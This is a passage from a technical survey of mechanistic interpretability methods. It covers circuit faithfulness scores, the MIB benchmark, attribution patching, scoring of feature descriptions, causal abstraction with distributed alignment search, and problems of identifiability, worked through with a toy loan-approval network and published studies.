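- Patching in activations from other sentences gave lower scores than using averages. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
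- Ablating at every position gave lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies.
- Sentences that mention the right name second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", scored higher than sentences that mention it first.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so the fairest test should ablate edges at those positions. That test gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's output does.

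A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If a researcher averages first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 5/5, or 100%. If she divides first, she gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first raised the IOI circuit's score substantially. Scores for single sentences also varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide the fact that the circuit's logit difference is far above the full model's on some sentences and far below it on others.

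Some of this variation is legitimate, because different replacements measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they didn't have to reverse-engineer it. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Patching that edge from another input changes nothing, which implies that the edge isn't part of the circuit, but setting it to zero destroys the position information, which implies that it is. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to recover the correct circuit, but the circuit they counted as correct assumed that edges were set to zero, while the methods used patching or approximated it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement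 for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The loan network has the same problem in a simpler form. For an approved applicant, the circuit {h1} scores 1. For a rejected applicant, ablation to zero changes nothing, so the formula gives 0/0. If the researcher instead patches in activations from an approved applicant, h2 becomes 1, the bank approves the rejected applicant, and {h1} scores 0. The circuit {h1, h2} scores 1 in both cases where the score is defined. One working unit is enough to approve, and both units must be off to refuse. The score for the approved applicant tests only the first of these facts, and the patching score for the rejected applicant tests only the second.

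Miller and colleagues also found that the score depends on the order of averaging and on how many sentences went into the average activation. This is harder to defend, because those choices don't correspond to different questions that anybody wants to ask about GPT-2.

### A shared benchmark

Methods for finding circuits are hard to compare when every study uses its own set-up. In April 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to give studies a common set-up. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

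Both tracks use IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a harder version. The track for variables adds RAVEL, which covers facts such as a city's continent. The benchmark includes four language models, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and uses a model for a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. It also fixes the corrupted version of each input and keeps some of the test data private.

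A method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and the benchmark calculates two scores from it:

- CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and the score rewards circuits whose components help the model get the right answer.
- CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and the score rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses.

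CPR and CMD can conflict. For example, leaving the negative name movers out of a circuit increases its preference for the right name, which raises CPR, but makes the circuit behave less like GPT-2, which worsens CMD.

Most of the leading methods rely on attribution patching. Testing every edge by activation patching would take one run per edge, so attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives:

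indirect effect ≈ (z(x) − z(x′)) · ∂m/∂z.

Attribution patching is exact only if the output changes linearly. If m = z² and z falls from 3 to 0, the real effect is 9, but the derivative at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × 3 = 18. Integrated gradients use the average derivative between the two values, which is 3, and give the correct answer of 3 × 3 = 9. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, and EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the derivative itself changes.

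In the original comparison, EAP-IG with averaging over inputs performed best on average at finding circuits. A public competition later that year added new methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams. The table gives private-test scores for the three combinations of task and model that the two strongest teams both attempted with their best methods on small models. Each entry lists CMD first and CPR second.

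| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Filtered edges | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |

The filtering method discards edges that help on some samples of the data and hurt on others. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from four methods. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.72 to 0.75 on these tasks, so all the methods did better than chance. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. The differences in CMD are mostly 0.01 or 0.02, and the private multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so these results don't support a ranking. Some failures are much larger. A method that scores whole paths through the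 network had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 small but 0.57 with Qwen 2.5.

The CMD and CPR in one cell can't describe the same circuits. A curve that averages 2.43 differs from 1 by at least 1.43 on average, so its CMD can't be 0.03. The method therefore produced one set of circuits that imitate GPT-2 and another that outperform it, and a reader looking for "the" IOI circuit has to choose between them.

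The competition also supports Miller and colleagues' point about matching the method to the test. The benchmark replaces activations with ones from corrupted inputs. For all 11 combinations of task and language model, EAP had a better CMD when it estimated the effect of that replacement than when it estimated the effect of replacing activations with averages. On IOI with GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 with corrupted inputs and 0.29 with averages.

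In the track on variables, a method's score is the share of interchange interventions that change the model's answer as a proposed causal account predicts. Distributed alignment search, which learns where a variable lies from labelled examples, did best of the original methods. For the continent of a city in Llama 3.1, it scored an average of 75% across layers, against 64% for features from a sparse autoencoder. One team raised this to 84% by adding a non-linear step. Arad and colleagues want more checks on such methods, because a flexible enough one may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

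### Results since the competition

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a replacement for integrated gradients, on the benchmark's circuit track with Llama 3.1, and reports that it works well for edges between large components. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, rates the causal strength of circuit discovery as strong and that of derivative-based methods as moderate. According to the survey, the main limitation of circuit discovery is its sensitivity to the set-up and to the choice of contrasting inputs. The survey also describes a sensible compromise, which is to rank edges by a fast estimate and then confirm the top ones by patching or ablation.

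A fixed benchmark lets researchers compare methods, but a circuit found on it may not work for other sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find circuits in GPT-2 for several versions of the IOI task, kept 5% of the edges, and tested each circuit on the other versions. The columns show the version used for the test.

| Version used to find the circuit | Two people | Two people, with filler text | Three people |
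|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| Two people, with filler text | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Three people | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.85 |

The circuit for ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But 0.07 is close to the score of an empty circuit, and the circuit found with filler text did better than this one on the ordinary sentences. These results are therefore stronger evidence that EAP finds poor small circuits than that good circuits fail to transfer.

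They are compatible with EAP's CMD of 0.03, though the set-ups may differ, because large circuits account for most of the area under a curve. If size is plotted on a linear scale, circuits with less than 1% of the network account for at most about 2% of the area. A method can therefore get an excellent CMD even if its smallest circuits, the only ones a person could hope to read, hardly work.

### Scoring descriptions of features

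A circuit is more useful if somebody can say what its parts respond to. Writing such descriptions by hand is slow, so Bills and colleagues automated it in 2023. According to *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the procedure runs many texts through a model, collects those that activate a unit most, and asks a larger language model to describe what they have in common. Researchers now do the same for the features of sparse autoencoders. The descriptions can be vague, and *Circuit Insights* gives the example "variety of words on variety of topics", so researchers need a way to score them. Three kinds of test are common.

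One test of a description is how well it predicts activations. A language model reads the description and some new text, then guesses how strongly the feature will respond to each word. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations, so the test measures only association. In the loan network, the description "lives in the first group of postcodes" would have a 0.8 correlation with h1, even though h1 never receives the postcode.

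Detection is an easier version of the same test. A judge model reads the description and a mixture of texts, and picks out those that should activate the feature. The score again measures an association if the texts are ordinary samples. It measures a causal effect if the tester edits a text so that only the described property changes, because that is an intervention on the input. Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose a method that includes a simple check of this kind. It uses the model's weights to list words that should activate a feature, feeds them to the model, and keeps only those that do. This provides evidence about what causes the feature to activate, but not about what the feature does afterwards.

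To measure a feature's effect, the tester has to look at the output. One shortcut is to multiply the feature's outgoing weights by the weights of the last layer, which gives a list of words that the feature should make more likely. This predicts the feature's direct effect and ignores the layers in between. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat these words as an optional part of a description because they can be noisy and the method has no way to validate them. A causal test is to turn the feature up or down during a run and check whether the output changes as the description predicts.

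| Test | What the tester changes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations | Nothing | The description goes with the activation |
| Detection in ordinary text | Nothing | The description goes with the activation |
| Detection in edited text | The input | The described property causes the activation |
| Reading the outgoing weights | Nothing | The feature should promote certain words |
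| Turning the feature up or down | The feature | The feature affects the output as described |

Joshi and colleagues classify automatic descriptions as evidence of association, and cite work from 2025 in which such descriptions scored well even on random structure. A description can therefore score highly for predicting a feature's activations even if the model never learned that feature and doesn't use it.

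Redundancy causes the same problem for tests of the output as for tests of circuits. "Has a steady income" is the right description of h1, but a tester who only set h1 to 0 for approved applicants would see no change in the output and reject the description.

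## Testing a causal account of a whole computation

A circuit score shows which parts of a network matter, and a feature description covers one part at a time. An explanation of how the network works is a larger claim about what the parts compute together, such as "the network records whether the applicant has a steady income, and approves her if she does". Causal abstraction is a way to test such claims. The tester writes the claim as a small structural causal model, says which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks whether changes to the network have the effects that the small causal model predicts.

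### A small model of a large one

Researchers can know every low-level causal fact about a network and still not understand it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of those facts.

They answer by comparing two causal models. The low-level model, L, is the network. The high-level model, H, is the account. For the loan network, H could be

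Z := A, y := Z,

where Z records steady income. An alignment connects the two models. It gives each variable in H its own group of variables in L and a rule for translating their values. Here Z gets h1 and h2, with (0, 0) translated as 0 and (1, 1) as 1. The combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) have no translation, because no applicant produces them. B and h3 belong to no group.

H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the account,

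τ(L after i) = H after ω(i),

where τ translates the network's values into the account's. For example, do(h1 := 0, h2 := 0) corresponds to do(Z := 0), and both give y = 0. (Inference equivariance has the same form but covers only ordinary runs.)

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values. The loan account drops B and h3, treats h1 and h2 as one variable, and gives that variable two values. It leaves out the fact that the network holds two copies of the applicant's income, so it can't predict what happens if only one copy changes.

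### Swapping activations between two runs

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, and many would set activations to values that never occur. Testers mostly use interchange interventions, which are a form of activation patching:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activations that correspond to Z.
3. Run it on the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
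4. Make the same change in the account, by running it on the base with Z set to its value for the source.
5. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these trials in which the model's output matches the account's prediction. In the loan account, y always equals Z, so after a swap y should equal the source's A. The table shows the results of testing three ideas about where Z is, using four equally likely pairs.

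| Base A | Source A | Predicted y | y after swapping h1 and h2 | y after swapping h1 | y after swapping h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IIA | | | 100% | 75% | 50% |

Swapping h3 never changes the output, but h3 still scores 50% because the base and source have the same income in half the pairs. With only the two pairs whose incomes differ, the scores would be 100%, 50% and 0%. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the account's accuracy on ordinary runs. A reader therefore needs to know what a useless component would score on the same pairs.

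A swap is most informative when the predicted output differs from the outputs for both the base and the source. Geiger and colleagues use a task with four shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs of shapes match or neither does. In the causal account, one variable represents whether the first pair matches, another represents whether the second does, and the output compares them. Take the base "triangle, triangle, triangle, square" and the source "square, triangle, triangle, triangle". Exactly one pair matches in each, so both answers are "false". But if the first variable comes from the source and the second from the base, both variables indicate a mismatch and the answer should be "true", so a component that only carried the source's answer would fail the test.

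Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm and used code to confirm that the account holds for every swap. The network has only 81 possible inputs, but allowing two sources at once gives more than half a million swaps. In a trained network, testers have to sample the swaps instead of trying them all.

### Resampling what should not matter

Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test whether inputs are interchangeable in the ways an account implies. The tester replaces a component's activation with its activation on a random input that, according to the account, should be equivalent for that component. If the component is irrelevant according to the account, any input can be used. The tester does this throughout the network and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. Geiger and colleagues treat the method as another case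 of causal abstraction.

To test the account "income reaches the decision through h1 and h2" by scrubbing the loan network, the tester takes h1 from a random applicant with the same income, h2 from another applicant with that income, and h3 from any random applicant. No decision changes. If the account names only h1, she takes h2 from any random applicant too. Half of the refused applicants then get h2 = 1 and the bank approves them, so 75% of all decisions stay the same. The table gives the results of both tests when she draws applicants from the bank's real records.

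| Account | IIA | Decisions that survive scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 carry income | 100% | 100% |
| h1 alone carries income | 75% | 75% |
| h3 alone carries income | 50% | 50% |
| h1, h2 and h3 together carry income | 100% | 100% |
| h1 and h2 carry postcode | 90% | 82% |

Both tests reject accounts that leave out a component the decision depends on, but neither rejects the account that includes h3 unnecessarily. In the extreme case, if an account specified that every detail of the input matters to every component, scrubbing would only replace activations with identical ones, and the account would pass automatically.

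With equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant, both scores for the postcode account would fall to 50%.

The test result also depends on which behaviour the tester measures. Suppose she replaces h1 and h2 with the activations of a single random applicant and measures only the approval rate. It stays at 50%, although half the individual decisions have changed.

### Learning where a variable is

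In both tests, the tester has to say in advance where each variable is. This is difficult in larger networks, where a variable may lie along a direction in activation space that matches no single unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did well in the benchmark's track on variables, learns the direction. With a single direction d of length 1, it swaps only the part of the activations that lies along d:

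h′ = h_base + d (d · (h_source − h_base)).

In the loan network, d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 works perfectly. If the base is (1, 1, 1) and the source is (0, 0, 0), the product in brackets is −√2, h′ is (0, 0, 1), and the bank turns the applicant down. One direction covers both copies of income, and the tester didn't need to know that there were two.

To train DAS, a researcher first chooses the account, the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. A program then draws random bases and sources, computes what the account predicts for each swap, and adjusts the directions until the network's outputs match those predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out examples.

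A low score can mean that the account is wrong. It can also mean that the variable is in another layer, needs more dimensions or doesn't lie along straight directions, or that training failed. A high score shows that some direction produces the predicted outputs. This is weaker evidence than the same score for a location the tester named beforehand, because the program searched for a direction that would score well.

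### When the mapping does the computing

Researchers often assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store variables along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues worry that this is too restrictive. Their definition allows any reversible translation of the activations, and they want researchers to find out by experiment which translations are useful.

The loan network shows the danger of allowing any translation. Suppose somebody claims that it first checks whether income and postcode match, and then works out the decision from the postcode:

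M := 1 if A = B, otherwise 0,

y := B if M = 1, otherwise 1 − B.

These equations give the right decision for every applicant. To test them, translate the hidden units as follows.

| h1, h2, h3 | M | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one test, the base is an applicant with A = 1 and B = 1, and the source is an applicant with A = 1 and B = 0. The bank approves both. Taking M from the source gives M = 0 and B = 1, which translates back to the activations 0, 0, 1. The bank then refuses, as the account predicts. The bank's decision matches the account's prediction for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the account has an IIA of 100%.

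But the translation compares income with postcode, and no part of the network does. The translation makes this comparison both when it turns activations into M and when it turns M back into activations. A rotation of the activations can't make the comparison, because whether two values match is not a weighted sum of them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. Their theorem has five assumptions:

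1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give every variable in the algorithm its own place, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

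Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, some reversible translation makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention. Roughly, the second assumption means that the whole input can be recovered from a layer's activations, so the translation can compute from them whatever the algorithm would compute. When a swap creates a combination that no real input produces, the third assumption means that the translation can match it to activations that lead to the required output.

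The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

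A translation can exist even if no one can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used DAS to train non-linear translations, using reversible neural networks, and compared them with rotations.

The first task was a numerical version of the one with four shapes. The network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. With rotations, IIA for the account with two matching variables dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were hard to find there. With non-linear translations, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The translation in these tests had ten layers, so it was deeper than the network itself. The most complex translations still reached an IIA of more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

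The second task, like the GPT-2 circuit's, was to complete sentences with the missing name. The account's one variable records whether the person giving something away is mentioned first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested the account on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but non-linear translations reached an IIA of 100% on all four sizes even when the models had random weights. On the largest model, an eight-layer translation was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

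The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because networks with random weights break its fifth assumption. The experiments therefore go beyond the proof here, but they fall short of it with another account. For the first task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an account whose only internal variable is a copy of the first input, and its IIA stayed at about 50% even with non-linear translations. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the translation scored more than 99% on those examples, so it was probably too small to handle the full set. In practice, researchers can match some algorithms, though not all, to networks that don't run them.

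### Restricting the mapping

Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the translations to linear ones if there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. On the largest Pythia model, rotations, which are linear, followed the model's ability much more closely than non-linear translations did. They found this intuitively encouraging but couldn't turn it into a formal argument. But rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can partly learn the task.

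Without a reason to assume linearity, a researcher has to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity. The income account needs a translation that only copies, while the matching account needs one that compares, so a preference for simple translations would favour the right account. But there is no agreed rule for choosing between a simple translation that scores 90% and a complicated one that scores 99%. Researchers faced the same choice with probes and proposed control tasks, penalties for complexity, and reports of accuracy at each level of complexity, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the matter.

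A more practical restriction is to test the translation on a new kind of example. Sutter and colleagues trained translations on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set. The non-linear translation failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and the rotation did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the earlier success on random weights depended on familiar names. Anyone who adds a non-linear step to DAS, as one team did in the 2025 competition, should run a test like this. However, it would miss the translation that compares income with postcode, because that translation works for every possible applicant.

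### Patching through a dormant pathway

Restricting the search to straight directions leaves another problem, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They showed that patching along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information. Their simplest example has three hidden units. These equations, with A as the input, reproduce the effect:

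u1 := A, u2 := 0, u3 := A, y := 2·u2 + u3.

On ordinary runs, y = A, and A affects y only through u3. The output does not depend on u1. It would change if u2 changed, but u2 is dormant, since it is 0 for every input.

Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with A = 0 as the base and A = 1 as the source, changes the activations from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and y from 0 to 1. Copying u3 would have the same effect on y, but this patch leaves u3 unchanged. The difference in u1 between the two runs sets the size of the patch, which adds half of that difference to u2, and u2 affects the output. A tester who saw only the outputs could conclude that the network carries A along v.

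Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output and patch again. Removing u1 leaves only u2, which is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. If the patch had kept its effect, that would count as evidence against the illusion. The second is to compare how much the disconnected and connected parts vary across ordinary inputs. Here u1 varies and u2 never does, which is a warning sign of the illusion.

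According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a method and aren't necessarily a basic flaw, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop causal abstraction, is an author of both the original paper and the reply. Jørgensen and colleagues repeated the point about definitions in 2025.

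Patching along v does change y, so someone who wants to control the output can use it. It misleads only someone who wants to know how the network produces its ordinary outputs. Most accounts of how a network works try to explain exactly that, so people testing them still need the checks. Grant and colleagues reported in 2026 that interventions can push activations outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways, which suggests that the problem is not confined to toy networks.

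### A part with more effect than the whole

Copying only the part of a state along a learned direction has often changed outputs more than copying the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the median score for DAS was two to three times the score for copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that most of this excess comes from how researchers train the direction, although it can look as if DAS has isolated a variable from interfering material.

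Their argument starts by dividing a state into perpendicular parts. The effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, exactly if the output responds linearly and approximately otherwise. In the three-unit network, changing A from 0 to 1 has an effect of +1 along v, −1 along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and +1 along u3. These add up to 1, the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction, and it doesn't have to be a purer version of the variable for this to happen.

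The usual training objective for DAS, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding directions that make the predicted answer more likely. In the three-unit network, the direction with the largest effect is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it changes y by

(2 × 0.55 + 0.71) × (0.44 + 0.71) ≈ 2.08,

about twice the change that the input itself causes. IIA would usually hide this. If any y above 0.5 counts as an approval, an effect of 1 and an effect of 2.08 are both simply correct.

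Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this on the last state before a language model's output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. On a task about the sentiment of film reviews, DAS directions had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. The researchers then kept DAS but replaced cross-entropy with an objective that penalises any difference from the effect of changing the input. This brought the effects close to the right size across fourteen models. Because only the objective changed, this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at that last state.

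They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Bao and colleagues (2026) also changed the objective, so that the patched model has to match a whole distribution of next words instead of making one answer as likely as possible. These proposals limit how testers choose a direction, in addition to requiring that it be straight.

The comparison is harder to interpret earlier in a network. DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at most of the places that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, including some where copying the state had no significant effect. But copying a state can also have no effect because the state has a duplicate elsewhere, like h2 in the loan network. Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for this by also copying each state together with one other region of the same layer, and using whichever effect is larger. This would catch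 a pair such as h1 and h2 if they were in different regions, but it could miss a variable with three or more copies.

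## When incompatible causal accounts fit equally well

Causal tests usually score one account at a time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out another account that scores equally well. In the loan network, the circuits {h1} and {h2} share no unit, but both have a faithfulness of 1 for an approved applicant when the tester sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Two researchers who each tested only one of these circuits could therefore report different units as the cause of the approval.

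### Identifiability and equivalence classes

A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the available evidence. If you know only that x + y = 10, the sum is identifiable but x is not, no matter how precisely you measure the sum. The pairs (3, 7) and (6, 4) belong to the same equivalence class, which is a set of answers that fit the evidence equally well.

Joshi and colleagues treat hypotheses about a model as equivalent if no interaction available to the researcher can tell them apart. They compare this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, so you need a magnet to tell them apart. Which hypotheses are equivalent therefore depends on what the researcher can do, as well as on the model.

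*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between them. Someone who has seen only applicants with A = B can't tell whether the bank uses income or postcode, but seeing its decision on one applicant with A = 1 and B = 0 would be enough to tell. The second is overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough to produce the result. More applicants won't show whether h1 or h2 "really" caused an approval, because the two are always equal. According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects methods that work from recorded data, such as probes, and overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit searches.

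The paper recommends dealing with underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example only simple ones. That wouldn't help the person who has seen only applicants with A = B, because "approve if income is steady" and "approve if B = 1" are equally simple. She needs to see applicants with A ≠ B to tell the two rules apart.

The loan network's causal structure is still observable. Changing h1 and h2 separately and then together shows that either is enough for approval. Nobody can observe which of them is "the" cause, because there is no such fact, though researchers often write as if there were. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, quote six papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, including the paper on the missing name by Wang and colleagues.

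### Queries, surrogates and discrepancies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the network, and judging it by how well it answers questions about the network. A researcher has to choose three things:

- the queries, and how much weight each one gets;
- the surrogates she is willing to accept, such as circuits or weighted sums;
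- the discrepancy, D, which measures how far a surrogate's answer is from the network's.

The error of a surrogate e is its average discrepancy over the queries:

L(e) = E[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a query drawn according to the weights. The task is identifiable if only one surrogate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

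The paper illustrates this with a network that has two copies of one input, like h1 and h2. The table illustrates it with the loan network. Each surrogate is the loan network with every unit outside the circuit fixed at 0, so intervening on one of those units has no effect on the surrogate. Each entry is the share of applicants for whom the surrogate makes the same decision as the full network.

| Circuit | Ordinary run | h1 set to 1 | h1 set to 0 | h2 set to 1 | h2 set to 0 |
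|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {h1} | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| {h2} | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| {h1, h2} | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| {h1, h2, h3} | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If we compare the four circuits only on ordinary runs, they all fit equally well. Preferring the smallest makes things worse, because it keeps {h1} and {h2} and discards {h1, h2}, which contains exactly the units that matter. A rule that treats h1 and h2 alike also can't choose between {h1} and {h2}, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

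If all five queries count equally, {h1} and {h2} each have an error of 0.2, while the two larger circuits have none. A preference for small circuits is now useful because it removes the idle h3. So the researcher needs to run the extra interventions first and then apply the preference for simplicity.

When at least one surrogate is exactly right, adding queries can reduce the number that fit perfectly but never increase it. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the surrogates, and backup components may respond only in some contexts. The framework doesn't stop a researcher from choosing queries that favour the explanation she prefers. She only has to declare her choices so that readers can treat them as assumptions.

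Familiar scores fit the same pattern. For interchange-intervention accuracy, the queries are swaps between runs, the surrogates are alignments between the account and the network, and the discrepancy is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the accuracy is 1 − L. For probe accuracy, the queries involve no intervention.

### An exhaustive search

Méloux and colleagues studied how often incompatible accounts pass existing tests by training networks small enough that they could try almost every possible account. Their first example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each. It had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

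They searched this network in two ways. The circuit-first search tried every circuit and kept those that gave the right output for all the test inputs. It then looked for ways to assign each unit in those circuits a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the unit's activations. The algorithm-first search started with a logical formula for XOR, tried placing its intermediate steps in different groups of units, and kept the placements with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

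The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, giving about 45,500 accounts of one tiny network. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, including at least one for each.

They then repeated both searches on many networks, with two to five units in each hidden layer and several different gates to learn.

| Search | Median number of accounts, two units per layer | Median number of accounts, five units per layer | Networks with exactly one account |
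|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 | None |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 | Under 2% |

These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. The circuit-first numbers are also underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that contained more than 70% of the network.

Changes to training helped a little at best. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer accounts per gate, but the improvement stopped at about four gates. Training to a much smaller error slightly reduced the number of formulas that passed. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the average number of accounts rose from 107,000 to 285,000 because each circuit had more possible labellings.

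Many of these accounts differ less than the totals suggest. In another example network, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed. One of them amounts to "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another to "it is not the case that both or neither are 1". Few people would say these two disagree about causes, since their steps can occupy the same two units and swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 turns one formula into the other.

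Two of the circuit-first accounts for this network also show that the test for labellings is weak. They differ only in whether the output depends on one or both of the two units that feed it. They predict different outputs only when both units are 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. The test uses only ordinary inputs, so both accounts pass. A researcher could tell them apart by copying one unit's activation from another run, which can make both units 0.

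Some of the disagreement remains despite these objections. The same formula passed when its "at least one input is 1" step was assigned to either of two units, and exchanging 0 and 1 doesn't turn one unit into the other. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring smaller circuits still left more than one account. The study is therefore strong evidence that the criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation, but its totals are a poor measure of how many different mechanisms a network could have.

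They also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit. They acknowledge that this network is still tiny compared with a language model, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

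### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will produce one even when there is no real effect.

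A neural network with random weights can serve as a control in interpretability research. It has learned nothing, so an analysis that gives the same results for it as for a trained network has not found anything that depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for saliency maps in 2018. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the weights. If such a map outlines an object in a picture, the outline is not evidence that the network learned to recognise the object.

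Sparse autoencoders are open to the same check. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared the trained version with three others:

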